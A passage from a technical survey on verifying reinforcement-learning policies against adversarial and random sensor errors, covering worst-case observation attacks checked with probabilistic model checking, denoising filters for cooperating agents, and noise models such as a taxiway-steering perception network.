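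Property impact is more useful for events that are hard to express as a reward. In one example, the taxi finishes its first job and then drives around forever with the next passenger on board, which Gross and colleagues call a deadlock. The query is P(fuel ≥ 4 U G(jobs = 1 ∧ ¬empty ∧ pass)), where G means "always from then on". The probability of a deadlock is 0 without an attack and rises to 0.19 when an attack shifts a single feature, `done`, by one.

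Property impact is an absolute difference, so it does not show whether the attack made the event more or less likely. For the robot at the crossing, an attack that makes the sensor always show "car" has a property impact of 0.01 on collisions, even though it prevents all of them.

### Trying every reading within ε

A property impact of 0 is only weak evidence of robustness, as Gross and colleagues acknowledge, because FGSM tests one false reading per state and another might succeed. In each reachable state s, their robustness checker instead runs the policy on the chosen feature's true value and every other reading within ε of it, and collects the resulting actions in a set Ω(s). This gives a permissive policy, as in feature abstraction, but the range of readings shifts with the true value. Storm again computes the lowest and highest probabilities.

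Let x(s) be the highest probability of eventually reaching a bad state from s. It is 1 in a bad state, and elsewhere

x(s) = max over a in Ω(s) of Σₛ′ Tr(s, a, s′) · x(s′).

This is Zhang and colleagues' equation with the reward replaced by an event, whose probability the attacker maximises. It also describes Russo and Proutiere's attacker, but with fewer options, because readings that trigger the same action are interchangeable. The taxi has six actions, so its attacker has at most six choices in each state, however many readings ε allows.

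A made-up taxi example with five states shows how the two methods differ. In the first state, a passenger is waiting one cell away and the taxi has 4 units of fuel. The policy fetches the passenger if the gauge shows at least 4. Otherwise it leaves for the station, and another taxi takes the job. Fetching the passenger burns one unit, so in the second state the passenger is on board and 3 units remain. The policy then drives straight to the destination if the gauge shows at least 4, and refuels first otherwise. Refuelling guarantees delivery, while driving on with 3 units leaves the taxi stranded with probability 0.6. The other three states, "delivered", "stranded" and "job lost", are final.

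With a correct gauge the taxi fetches the passenger, refuels and delivers, so the probability of "stranded" is 0. With ε = 1 the attacker has these options:

| State | True fuel | Possible readings | Resulting actions | Highest probability of "stranded" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passenger one cell away | 4 | 3 | leave for the station | 0 |
| | | 4 or 5 | fetch the passenger | 0.6 |
| Passenger on board | 3 | 2 or 3 | refuel | 0 |
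| | | 4 | drive on | 0.6 |

FGSM pushes the policy away from its current action in both states. It lowers the first reading to 3, so the taxi leaves without the passenger and can't be stranded with one. The property impact is 0. The robustness checker carries the larger value in the second state, 0.6, back to the first state and returns it. The worst attack leaves the first reading unchanged and raises the second from 3 to 4.

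A badly calibrated gauge that always reads one unit too high would cause the worst case in this example without any attacker. It would show 5 and then 4, which triggers the same two actions.

Gross and colleagues find the worst attack on a real policy in the same way. For each state, they look up the action that gives the highest probability and find a reading that makes the policy choose it. The attacker can store these readings in a table and use each one as soon as its state comes up.

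When several actions give the same highest probability of the event, the attack has to use those that lead towards it. For example, if the sensor at the crossing may show anything, the highest collision probability is 0.5 from either state of the road. When a car is there, going gives 0.5, and so does waiting, because the attacker can still cause the collision later. But an attacker who always chose waiting would never cause a collision.

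Gross and colleagues call a policy (ε, α)-robust for a query and a feature if no ε-bounded attack on that feature changes the probability by more than α. To check this, they compare the original probability with the highest probability such an attack can produce if the attacker wants the event to happen, or the lowest if she wants to prevent it. The made-up taxi's policy is (1, 0.6)-robust but not (1, 0.5)-robust.

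The definition limits the change in risk, not the risk itself. A policy whose collision probability rises from 0.30 to 0.35 under attack is (1, 0.05)-robust. One whose probability rises from 0.01 to 0.15 is not, although it is safer both with and without the attack. Anyone deciding whether to deploy a policy therefore needs the highest collision probability under attack as well as α.

### Why the highest probability is a real attack

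For queries of the form "eventually φ" or "φ until ψ", an attack can achieve the maximum probability. In a finite MDP, some fixed choice of one action per state gives this maximum. Each chosen action is in Ω(s) because some permitted reading makes the policy choose it. Showing the policy that reading in each state defines an ε-bounded observation map, which produces the same Markov chain as the maximizing choice of actions. This maximum is therefore the exact worst case, apart from the numerical and modelling errors that affect every model-checking result.

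Methods for large networks usually give only a bound. Zhang and colleagues bounded how far the network's outputs could move within ε, and certified an action if the bound showed that no permitted reading could change it. In Pong, one of their agents kept its perfect score of 21 under a ten-step gradient attack, but the method could not certify any of its actions. The agent may have been completely robust, or a better attack might have beaten it. The robustness checker avoids this uncertainty because a whole-number feature has only 2ε + 1 readings, so it can try them all.

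Like the upper bound from feature abstraction, this worst case is a poor forecast of typical damage, because it assumes an attacker who knows the policy, the environment and the true state at every step. It also depends on which readings the attacker is allowed to produce. FGSM's formula can change the reading for a full tank from 10 to 11, which the policy's software might reject. *Pessimistic-Behavior / Greedy-Target Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026) rules out such cases by allowing only readings within the range of real states.

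### Results on four tasks

Gross and colleagues compared three attacks: the worst case for one feature, the property impact attack on the same feature, and ordinary FGSM on the whole observation. Besides the taxi policy, they tested one that avoids two moving obstacles, one that balances renewable and other energy in a power grid, and one that trades stocks. The models are small, with policy chains of 1,152 states for the power grid and 15,133 for collision avoidance, according to the tool's documentation.

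| Event | Feature attacked | ε | Original probability, as printed | Highest probability | Worst-case impact | PIA impact | FGSM impact, whole observation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi drives forever with a passenger | `done` | 1 | 0.0 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.19 | 0.00 |
| Taxi drives forever without a passenger | `done` | 1 | 0.0 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Taxi runs out of fuel with a passenger | fuel | 2 | 0.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.00 |
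| Collision within 100 steps | one obstacle's x position | 1 | 0.1 | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.46 | 0.87 |
| Blackout within 100 steps | non-renewable energy | 1 | 0.2 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.39 | 0.98 |
| Bankruptcy | selling price | 1 | 0.0 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.08 | 0.00 |

In three further taxi queries, where the attacker shifted the taxi's x or y position, all three attacks had an impact of 1.00.

The property impact attack often does much less damage than the worst-case attack. For the trading policy, it raised the probability of bankruptcy by only 0.08, while the worst attack on the same price feature raised it by 0.81. Someone who measured only property impact could have concluded that an error of one unit in the selling price hardly matters. A high property impact does prove a weakness, because the attack actually causes the measured change.

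FGSM on the whole observation was effective at causing collisions and blackouts but had no effect on the deadlock, running out of fuel with a passenger, or bankruptcy. A policy that takes almost any wrong action will eventually hit an obstacle. But to run out of fuel with a passenger on board, the taxi must first find the passenger and pick them up. FGSM also targets those decisions, so the event never happens, as in the example of the made-up taxi.

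For collisions and blackouts, FGSM has a slightly larger impact than the exact worst case for attacks on a single feature. This is possible because FGSM shifts every feature by up to ε. An exact worst-case calculation over all features at once would give an impact at least as large as FGSM's.

Two of the printed original probabilities must be wrong. If a blackout had a probability of 0.2 without an attack, no attack could change it by more than 0.8, yet the table gives impacts of 0.95 and 0.98. Subtracting the worst-case impact, 0.95, from the highest probability, 0.97, gives an original probability of about 0.02. For collisions, subtracting 0.86 from 0.87 gives 0.01 instead of the printed 0.1. The preprint and the published paper have the same figures. The attacks look worse after the correction, because the trained policy almost never collides within 100 steps without an attack, and an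 error of one cell in one coordinate of one obstacle is enough to make a collision likely.

### Several sensors and step limits

The checker tests attacks on one feature at a time, so its results cannot rule out harm from a joint attack. Suppose the robot at the crossing has two road sensors and goes only if both show "clear". An attacker who controls one sensor can make the robot wait but cannot make it go in front of a car, so the highest collision probability stays at 0.01. An attacker who controls both sensors can raise it to 0.5.

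In principle, the checker could let several features vary together. With n features, it would have to try (2ε + 1)ⁿ readings in each state. The taxi's observation has 10 features, which gives 59,049 readings for ε = 1 and almost 10 million for ε = 2. The MDP would not grow beyond the full taxi model, since there are still only six actions, but covering all 8,576 states of that model with ε = 1 would mean running the policy about 506 million times. That may be feasible for a small network, but not for the Pong policy that Russo and Proutiere attacked, whose observation is an 84 by 84 pixel image.

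For larger observations, one could calculate bounds on the network's outputs instead of trying every reading. *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes bounds that are guaranteed to contain the output for every permitted reading. The resulting set of actions would include every action that a permitted reading can trigger, but it might also include some that none can. The model checker's highest probability would then be an upper limit that an attack might not be able to reach.

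Step limits also complicate the worst case, because the best attack may depend on how many steps are left. Suppose the attacker at the crossing can show any reading and wants a collision within three steps, counting the first draw as a step. The best fixed attack swaps the two readings and causes a collision with probability 0.18. But if the road is clear on the second draw, there is no time left to wait for a car and hit it. An attacker who keeps count would instead let the robot go, with a 0.01 chance of a collision, which raises the total probability to 0.8 · (0.8 · 0.01 + 0.2 · 0.5) + 0.2 · 0.5 = 0.1864.

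The collision and blackout queries in the table have a limit of 100 steps, so an attacker with a fixed table of readings may fall slightly short of their highest probabilities. At the crossing, the difference is negligible over 100 steps. Some queries without a step limit also require an attacker with memory. In one taxi query, the taxi has to visit the station and then run out of fuel. The attacker needs to know whether the visit has happened, which the taxi's state does not directly record.

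### Retraining the policy against an attack

One could try to filter out false readings before they reach the policy, or train the policy to cope with them. Adversarial training takes the second approach by continuing to train the policy while attacking its observations. Gross and colleagues did this with the taxi for 5,000 more episodes, using the property impact attack on `done` that had caused the deadlock. The property impact of `done` fell from 0.19 to 0, but that of every other feature was now 1.

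The 0 covers only the kind of attack the taxi met in training, so other attacks on `done` may still affect it. In the original policy, the worst attack on `done` had more than twice the impact of that attack. The values of 1 are ambiguous. Gross and colleagues interpret them as meaning that an attack on any other feature now causes a deadlock with certainty. But if the retrained taxi already drove around forever without an attack, an attack that ended the deadlock would also have a property impact of 1. The retrained policy's deadlock probability without an attack would show which explanation is correct.

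Zhang and colleagues had poor results with adversarial training too. A policy for Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, earned an average reward of 3,168 after ordinary training. A policy trained with attacks in half of its steps earned only 174, even when tested without attacks.

They had more success when they penalized the policy during training for any change of action that a permitted reading could cause. For Humanoid, a simulated robot with 376 numbers in its state, the penalty raised the average reward from 884 to 6,074 under the strongest attack they tried, and from 5,271 to 6,624 without an attack. Unlike training against an attack on `done`, the penalty covers errors in all features at once, which makes it harder for the weakness to move from one feature to another.

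*On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* (2025) cites a 2023 finding by Korkmaz that the most robust game-playing agents of the time were still vulnerable to changes in certain directions that did not depend on the policy.

### Attacks and defences since 2025

Researchers now routinely treat the attacker's problem as an MDP. *Pessimistic-Behavior / Greedy-Target Q-Learning* (November 2026) uses this formulation to train a second network to attack a frozen policy. *State-Aware Perturbation Optimization for Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses it to plan false readings over long periods. The newer work still mostly measures damage as lost reward, so its results cannot be compared directly with the probabilities in the table.

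*Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that the best defences based on diffusion models can now weaken attacks that stay within ε, even when ε is large. The robustness checker could test a policy together with such a defence, as long as the combination has no memory.

The robustness checker allows an error of up to ε at every step, whereas *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026) treats ε as a budget for the whole run. Its method guarantees a minimum performance against any attacker who stays within that budget. A total budget is more realistic if each false reading uses up the attacker's resources or risks discovery. A model checker could handle such a budget by including the remaining amount in the state. If the errors must add up to at most ε, this would multiply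 the number of states by at most ε + 1. The made-up taxi would be no safer under a total budget, since its worst attack needs only one error of one unit.

The biggest change is for agents that remember earlier observations. *Epsilon-Nash Equilibria in History-Dependent SA-MDPs* (2026) presents the first algorithm that computes approximately optimal strategies for such an agent and its attacker. Russo and Proutiere had already found that memory helps. Their attack on MountainCar cut performance by 16.8% when the policy had a memory and by 49.9% when it did not. An agent with a memory can notice readings that contradict each other. In the worst attack on the made-up taxi, the gauge shows 4 units before the taxi fetches the passenger and still shows 4 afterwards, although the trip used one. But the gauge that always reads one unit too high shows 5 and then 4, which looks normal, and the taxi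 is just as likely to be stranded.

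## Cooperating agents under attack, with and without noise filters

An alternative to retraining a policy to cope with false readings is to put a filter in front of it that tries to restore the true observation. In *Model Checking for Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Reactive Defense Methods*, Gross, Schmidl and colleagues (2023) computed how such filters affect the safety probabilities of cooperating agents.

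### Several policies as one

In a cooperative task, several agents act at the same time and share one reward. Each agent i has its own policy πᵢ and its own observation function Oᵢ, which may show it only part of the state. The environment responds to the combination of their actions, so an action in the MDP is a list with one entry per agent. The joint policy produces this list from the true state:

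π(s) = (π₁(O₁(s)), π₂(O₂(s)), …, πₙ(Oₙ(s))).

COOL-MC can then treat the team as a single policy. In each reachable state, it computes each agent's observation, gets an action from each network, and follows only the resulting joint action.

Gross and colleagues call this valid only if the agents' observations, taken together, "reveal" the next state. The calculation doesn't require this condition for policies that are already trained, because the true state determines every observation and each observation determines an action. The chain would be well defined even if all the agents were blind. The condition matters when comparing a team with the best achievable result, because Storm's highest probability is for a policy that sees the full state. Agents with partial views may be unable to match that probability.

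The agents must be memoryless. If they choose actions at random, the tool follows only each agent's most probable action. This shortcut gave a collision probability of 0 instead of 1 in *Crazy Climber*, but it does not affect the results below, because the agents learned by deep Q-learning. Each agent's network estimates the future reward of every action, and the agent always takes the action with the highest estimate.

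*A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2026) identifies teams and policies with memory as the two settings that most clearly show the limits of current methods. *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) covers both, but checks each agent separately and counts a violation if at least one agent breaks its own rule. This takes much less computation than building a joint chain. However, two trains can each take a sensible route and still collide, and only a model of the whole team gives the probability of such a collision.

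### Three tasks

In the job shop, four machines must finish two jobs before a deadline. Each machine performs one operation per job, and some operations have to wait for others. The run ends early if two machines work on the same job at once, if a machine starts an operation out of order, or if the energy budget runs out. The energy price varies, and breakdowns delay operations in 10% of cases. Each agent sees the price, the budget, the time, the status of all machines, and the remaining work on its own operations and those it directly depends on.

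In the second task, three trains have to reach their stations in time without colliding. In 5% of cases a train has to stop because of a malfunction. Every agent sees the full state.

The dining philosophers problem is a classic puzzle about sharing resources. Philosophers sit around a table with one fork between each pair of neighbours, and each needs both adjacent forks to eat. An agent sees its own hunger level and its neighbours', and chooses to eat or think. The run ends if two philosophers reach for the same fork or if one starves.

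| | Job shop | Trains | Three philosophers |
|---|---|---|---|
| States, full MDP | 10,331,493 | 217 | 190 |
| Transitions, full MDP | 2,037,223,057 | 31,372 | 855 |
| States, joint policy's chain | 11,629 | 11 | 7 |
| Transitions, joint policy's chain | 27,157 | 16 | 7 |
| Total time | 8,440 s | 7 s | 1 s |

The chain sizes are for the queries on the probabilities that all jobs finish, that all trains arrive, and that the philosophers' run ends. Other queries give slightly different sizes.

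Storm ran out of memory on the full job shop after 22 minutes. Fixing the joint policy cut the number of states by a factor of almost 900 and the number of transitions by a factor of 75,000, a far larger reduction than on the grid with two moving obstacles.

The job shop took about 0.7 seconds per state, compared with 0.003 seconds on the 10-by-10 grid, partly because the tool considers every joint action in each state before keeping one. Four machines with three actions each have 3⁴ = 81 joint actions. Eighteen philosophers with two actions each have 2¹⁸ = 262,144, and this was the largest group that Gross and colleagues could handle. Checking the full MDP already failed with 11 philosophers. When agents take turns, as in Gross (2025), *Turn-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model Checking*, the number of actions per state does not multiply this way.

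### Why the filter belongs in the model

The filters are denoisers, networks trained to turn a disturbed observation back into the clean one. If δᵢ is the attack on agent i and Dᵢ is its filter, the agent takes the action

πᵢ(Dᵢ(δᵢ(Oᵢ(s)))).

Both δᵢ and Dᵢ are observation maps. Leaving out one or both gives the other three cases, so the same method covers all four. A filter succeeds if the agent takes the action it would have taken with the clean observation, even if the restored observation differs slightly from the clean one.

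Even a small error can change an action. Suppose two neighbouring philosophers both have hunger level 3. The first eats if she is at least as hungry as the second, and the second eats only if he is hungrier than the first, so the first eats and the second waits. If an attack makes the second read his own level as 3.1, he also reaches for the shared fork and the run ends. A filter with a very small average error can cause the same failure without any attack, for example by changing his correct reading of 3 to 3.02 while leaving the other level at 3.

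### The four-way comparison

Gross and colleagues attacked every agent in every visited state with one FGSM step of size 0.1.

| Event | Plain | Attacked | Filtered | Attacked and filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job shop: jobs not finished | 0.42 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| Job shop: two machines on one job | 0.22 | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| Job shop: wrong order | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Job shop: time runs out | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
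| Job shop: bankruptcy | 0.004 | 0.1 | 0.004 | 0.004 |
| Trains: not all arrive | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Trains: crash | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Trains: delay | 0.0975 | 0.0975 | 0.0975 | 0.0975 |
| Trains: train 2 arrives before train 1 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Philosophers: run ends in failure | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The attack made bankruptcy 25 times as likely, but it raised the probability of not finishing the jobs by only 0.02. Under attack, the probabilities of the separate failures add up to 0.61, but the probability of not finishing is only 0.44, so some runs must count towards more than one event. For example, a run could finish its last job with the last of its budget. The rise in bankruptcy therefore does not mean that one more run in ten failed to finish the jobs.

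The job shop team was also weak without any attack, failing to finish in 42% of runs. Gross and colleagues were not aiming for optimal performance, and the filter could at best restore this level. *Testing for Coordination Failures in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Gross, Betten and Spieker, 2026) looks for failures in unattacked teams using less computation. It flags starting states where the agents' estimates of their shared future reward disagree, and tests only those. This finds failures more often than random testing in most of the experiments, but in one game at least 63% of failures involved no such disagreement at any step.

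Under attack, no trains crashed, and train 2 still arrived before train 1 with probability 0.99, so the additional failures must involve train 1 or train 3. The probability of a delay, 0.0975, would round to 0.1. The attack may have used up the trains' spare time, so that any malfunction made one of them too late.

For the philosophers, the filter alone causes the failure, but the failure probability of 1 does not show how often the filter makes mistakes. The original chain has seven states and seven transitions, so every state has exactly one successor and the team repeats the same steps forever. The full model's size is also consistent with a task without randomness. In such a task, the probability of failure can only be 0 or 1, and a single wrong action can change it from one to the other.

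Gross and colleagues conclude that in most cases the filters do not make the policies perform worse. This holds for nine of the ten rows, but those nine cover only two tasks, with five rows from the job shop and four from the trains. Counted by task, the filters made one of the three teams perform worse. In five of the nine rows the attack had no effect, so the filter had nothing to repair.

### How demanding the test was

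The paper defines every feature as a whole number. The attack shifts a feature by at most 0.1, which produces readings such as 3.1 that no true state can have. Rounding to the nearest whole number would therefore undo the attack. Rounding needs no training and doesn't change correct readings, so the philosophers would have kept their failure probability of 0. In this test, the trained filters could at best match rounding, and for the philosophers they did far worse.

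Plausible false readings are much harder to filter out. Rounding, for example, does not remove a shift of one whole unit. For camera images, *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* describes an attack that can remove a pedestrian from a crossing while keeping the picture realistic. The attack defeated every defence tested, including those based on diffusion models, and cut rewards by more than half.

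The filters also had an easier test because they had trained on the attack they later faced. For each task, Gross and colleagues collected states while the agents were training (1,000 for the job shop, 11 for the trains and 7 for the philosophers) and attacked them with the same FGSM step. The last two numbers equal the sizes of the policies' chains, so these filters may have trained on every state their team normally visits. But more than 99% of the training data for the trains and philosophers came from shuffling the numbers within attacked observations, which can put one feature's value in another's place. The filters' training losses ranged from 0.0005 to 2 million, so at least one filter restored its data very badly.

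FGSM is not a worst case either, and here it attacks each agent separately, without accounting for how their mistakes will combine. *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks* (Ahmed, 2026) shows how much the choice of attack can matter. Four agents had to find their way across an 8-by-8 grid, and one gradient-sign step of size 0.20 cut their success rate from 95.8% to 2.5%. A ten-step attack of the same size, usually the stronger kind, left it at 72.5% in the worst of five attempts. These rates come from 30 simulated episodes per attack. The paper also tested smoothing as a defence, to make the policy less sensitive to small errors. Smoothing the policy after training reduced success without an attack to below 60%. Adding the smoothing during reinforcement learning kept it at 95.0%, with 77.5% under the worst attack.

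Extending the robustness checker to teams would mean collecting each agent's possible actions separately and allowing every combination of them. Each agent's network takes only that agent's observation as input, so the number of readings to try is the sum across agents, not the product. With errors of up to one unit in every feature, each of the three philosophers has 3³ = 27 possible readings, so a state needs 81 network evaluations. The full model has only 190 states, so the exact worst case would have been easy to compute. For the job shop, the resulting model could approach the size of the full MDP, which was too large for Storm.

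Allowing every combination assumes that each agent has its own sensors. If all four machines get the energy price from one meter, a fault in that meter gives them all the same false price. Separate attacks can show one machine a price that is too high and another a price that is too low, so the measured damage may differ from what a faulty shared meter would cause.

Finally, FGSM calculates its step from the policy alone, without accounting for the filter that then changes the result. An attacker who knows about the filter would attack the filter and policy as one network. *Towards Deep Neural Network Architectures Robust to Adversarial Examples* (2014) reports that filters removed much of the noise from attacked images, but that a new attack on the filter and classifier together needed smaller changes than an attack on the classifier alone.

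Xiong, Eappen and colleagues (2022), in *Defending Observation Attacks in Deep Reinforcement Learning via Detection and Denoising*, ran this missing test on simulated robots. They also added a detector so that the filter changes only observations that look abnormal. Without an attack, the defended policies kept 91% to 100% of their reward. When the attacker targeted the detector, filter and policy together, the reward was up to 28% lower than under an attacker who did not know about the defence, though in many cases it was higher. A detector of this kind might have helped the philosophers, but it compares each observation with earlier ones, so the defended policy would no longer be memoryless.

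### Defences against a moving adversary

An adversary can also interfere with an agent physically, without touching its sensors. In *On Assessing The Safety of Reinforcement Learning algorithms Using Formal Methods*, Nouwou Mindom, Nikanjam and colleagues (2021) had an agent cross a 6-by-6 grid while a second agent learned to collide with it. They tried two kinds of defence. The first, reward shaping, gives extra reward during training, based either on the distance to the goal or on how rarely collisions have happened in a cell. The second, a modified Q-learning algorithm, makes the agent take its second-best action whenever the best one would lead into the adversary. They then used the model checker PRISM to compute the probability that the agent reaches the goal.

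| Defence | Collision rate after training | Goal within 100 steps | Goal eventually |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.41 | 0 | 0 |
| Reward shaping, distance | 0.05 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Reward shaping, collisions | 0.30 | 0 | 0 |
| Modified Q-learning | 0.00 | 0 | 0 |

Modified Q-learning is the best defence against collisions, but its agent avoids the adversary so much that it never reaches the goal. Nouwou Mindom and colleagues conclude that none of the four agents is safe.

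These probabilities are less reliable than those for the teams because the chain is an estimate. Its states are the agent's 36 possible locations, and its transitions come from the learned action values over 100 further episodes. It leaves out the adversary's position, which the agent's next move depends on, and has no state for a collision. The probability of 0.1 for distance-based shaping also seems too low given the training rewards, which averaged about 23 points per episode. Reaching the goal earns at most 91 points, and an episode that ends in a collision or runs out of time loses about 100. To average 23, this agent must have reached the goal in more than half of its episodes, unless the totals include the shaping bonuses.

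A chain that records both positions would need only 36 · 36 = 1,296 states, plus one for a collision. With both trained policies fixed, a model checker could compute the probability of reaching the goal without a collision directly from the rules of the grid.

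## Random noise in a robot's sensors and in a quantum policy

Most sensor errors occur without an attacker. If engineers know the probability of each error, they can include it in the Markov chain. The model checker then computes the safety probability of the noisy system, instead of the worst case that an attacker could cause.

### From a noisy sensor to a random policy

Let T(o | s) be the probability that the sensor shows o when the true state is s. In *Observational Robustness and Invariances in Reinforcement Learning via Lexicographic Objectives*, Jarne Ornia, Romao and colleagues (2022) call T a noise kernel. A deterministic policy responds to the reading o with the action π(o), so summing over all readings gives

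Tr(s, s′) = Σₒ T(o | s) · Tr(s, π(o), s′).

Several readings may trigger the same action. Adding up their probabilities gives the probability that the policy takes action a in the true state s:

π_T(a | s) = Σ T(o | s), taken over all o with π(o) = a.

The chain's transition probabilities are then Σₐ π_T(a | s) · Tr(s, a, s′), the formula Gross and Spieker use for policies that choose actions at random. A deterministic policy with a noisy sensor therefore behaves exactly like a stochastic policy with an error-free sensor, as long as each error depends only on the current true state.

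This equivalence also shows how much computing time noise adds. In one of Gross and Spieker's tasks, an agent dodges two obstacles. Following only the policy's most probable action gave a chain with 625 states in 1.5 seconds. Following every action with a positive probability gave 15,625 states and took 1,325 seconds, although the probability of a collision within 100 steps was 0.84 both times. On a 5-by-5 grid, the agent and the obstacles can be arranged in 15,625 ways, and the obstacles alone in 625, so the most probable actions seem to keep the agent in a single cell. Checking the full MDP took only 2 seconds, so building the chain was again the slow part.

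Sensor noise often adds fewer actions than this, because many readings near the true value trigger the same action. The size of the chain depends on which errors are possible, not on how likely they are, so an error that happens once in a million readings adds as many states as one that happens once in ten.

### A plane that misreads its position

In *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) measured such noise in an experimental Boeing system that steers planes along taxiways. A neural network called TaxiNet estimates from a camera image how far the plane is from the centre line and which way it is pointing. A simple fixed rule then steers the plane left, right or straight ahead. The calculation is the same even though the learned component here is the sensor rather than the policy.

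They ran the network on 11,108 images for which the true position was known and recorded its outputs in a confusion matrix. Of the 7,035 images in which the plane pointed straight ahead, the network classified 4,748 as straight, 2,139 as pointing left and 148 as pointing right. The noise kernel for this heading gives these three outputs probabilities of 0.675, 0.304 and 0.021. A second matrix covers the position, which can be centre, left, far left, right or far right. The size of the model does not depend on the size of the network or the images.

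Suppose the plane is on the centre line and pointing straight ahead. Combining the two matrices with the steering rule gives these probabilities:

| Action | Probability |
|---|---|
| Straight ahead (correct) | 0.614 |
| Turn right | 0.266 |
| Turn left | 0.121 |

Both readings are correct with probability only 0.568. The correct action is more likely because two errors can cancel out. For example, if the network places the plane right of the centre line and pointing left, the rule still steers straight ahead.

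Păsăreanu and colleagues plotted the resulting safety probabilities as curves, but their published code is simple enough to follow by hand for a few moves. The plane can leave the taxiway in three. First, it turns right by mistake, with probability 0.266. With the plane now right of the centre line and pointing right, the rule steers it straight ahead instead of correcting, with probability 0.199. The rule then steers straight ahead again, with probability 0.172, and the plane leaves the taxiway. The probability of all three mistakes is 0.0091. Leaving on the left within three moves is about 160 times less likely, because the network correctly classifies 96% of cases where the plane points left and only 52% of cases where it points right.

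This accident results from several misreadings whose errors compound. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* explains that, because errors compound in this way, robustness at every step does not guarantee safety over a whole run. In the taxiway model, the probability of an accident approaches 1 as the number of moves grows.

Păsăreanu and colleagues also tested a safeguard that checks the network's internal activity for patterns associated with large errors. If the check fails, the system takes another picture, and after ten failures in a row it aborts. About 82% of the images pass. With the error rates for those images, the probability of leaving the taxiway within three moves falls from 0.0091 to about 0.0040.

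The model also makes aborting look extremely rare because it assumes that each picture fails independently. With a failure probability of 0.179, ten failures in a row have a probability of about 3 in 100 million. But if fog makes one picture fail, the next nine will probably fail too. The model also assumes that the test images represent the conditions in which the plane will operate, and that errors in position and heading are independent.

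### When the chain itself is an estimate

The numbers in a confusion matrix are estimates, so Păsăreanu and colleagues also computed confidence intervals for the safety probabilities. An ordinary query about a 30-step run took less than 0.1 seconds, but computing the intervals took more than two hours for any run longer than 4 steps.

The intervals also leave out every error that never occurred in the data. For example, the network never classified a plane pointing left as pointing right in 2,101 images, but the true rate could still be as high as about 0.14% at the 95% confidence level. If the plane also appeared to be centred, this error would make the rule steer further left and turn the plane beyond the permitted 35 degrees. It would add little to the total risk here, since most of that comes from the right-hand side, but in a safer system such unobserved errors could make up most of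 the risk. *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* (2025) describes a model that provably accounts for uncertainty about a perception system whose inner workings are unknown.

A robot's movements may be uncertain as well as its sensors. Dong, Zhao and Huang (2022), in *Dependability Analysis of Deep Reinforcement Learning based Robotics and Autonomous Systems*, studied robots controlled by deep reinforcement learning. They wrote dependability properties in temporal logic and built a Markov chain that describes how risks and failures develop as the robot interacts with its environment. They consider looking only at whether the robot completes its mission inadequate.

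Researchers can use a chain like this to analyze a robot without a complete model of it, but the chain's probabilities are less certain than those for the taxi with the coarse fuel gauge. The taxi's transition probabilities are part of the task's definition, while someone has to estimate a real robot's. The probabilities of rare failures are the hardest to estimate because such failures seldom appear in the data.

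The second problem is abstraction. A robot's position and speed vary continuously, so a finite chain has to merge many physical situations into one state. Suppose the state "close to an obstacle" covers slow robots, which never collide, and fast ones, which collide with probability 0.4 at each step. If both are equally common, the average is 0.2. A chain that uses this average at every step gives a collision probability of 0.89 over ten steps close to the obstacle. If each robot keeps its speed, the true figure is 0.50, because half of the robots are never in danger. To correct this error, the chain would need separate states for slow and fast robots, rather than more data on the same states.

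### Policies that noise leaves unchanged

Jarne Ornia and colleagues define a policy's robustness regret as its expected reward without noise minus its expected reward with noise. They call a policy maximally robust if this regret is at most zero, meaning that noise does not lower its expected reward, and they describe several kinds of policies that qualify.

A constant policy acts the same way whatever it observes, so noise can't affect it. Constant policies belong to a larger set of policies that stay the same when their behaviour is averaged over the possible readings, so that π_T = π. The noise determines which other policies are in this set. If a fuel gauge confuses levels 8, 9 and 10 with each other but reads all other levels correctly, any policy that acts the same at those three levels is unaffected. If repeated misreadings could lead from any level to any other, only policies that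 ignore the gauge would be unaffected.

Noise can also change a policy's actions without reducing its reward, if the new actions are as good as the original ones. For example, two actions might be optimal in every state, and the noise might only make the policy switch between them. Jarne Ornia and colleagues prove that the regret is zero whenever, in every state, making a single noisy decision and then following the original policy would not reduce the reward on average. They call their result the Inclusion Theorem because each of these sets of policies contains the previous one. A policy can also be maximally robust even though noise would reduce its reward in some state, if it never reaches that state.

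The guarantee for equally good actions does not extend to every safety probability. The proof relies on later rewards counting for less than earlier ones, but a query such as "does the taxi ever deliver its passenger?" has no such discount. Suppose the taxi is at the destination and can drop off the passenger or wait. Waiting once does not lower the probability of delivery, since the taxi can still deliver at the next step with certainty. But if a stuck sensor makes it wait every time, that probability falls from 1 to 0. For policies with π_T = π, the Markov chain is the same with and without noise, so every safety probability is also the same.

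A policy that ignores its observations is perfectly robust to noise in them, but it can rarely do its job. When Jarne Ornia and colleagues rewarded robustness from the start of training, the policy often became constant before it had ever solved the task. They therefore trained for reward alone during the first third of the steps, then looked for the most robust policy among those that kept about 99% of the reward. The word "lexicographic" in the paper's title refers to this ordering of goals, with reward first and robustness second.

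The method was tested in small grid worlds with random errors in the observed objects. In a world where the agent has to cross a field of lava, uniform noise reduced an ordinary policy's reward from 0.95 to 0.50, but a policy trained with the method fell only from 0.93 to 0.92. In a world with moving obstacles, the ordinary policy fell from 0.91 to 0.23 and the robust one from 0.91 to 0.77. These are averages over simulated runs, and in both cases the policy had trained with the same type of noise it later faced.

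### Noise inside a quantum policy

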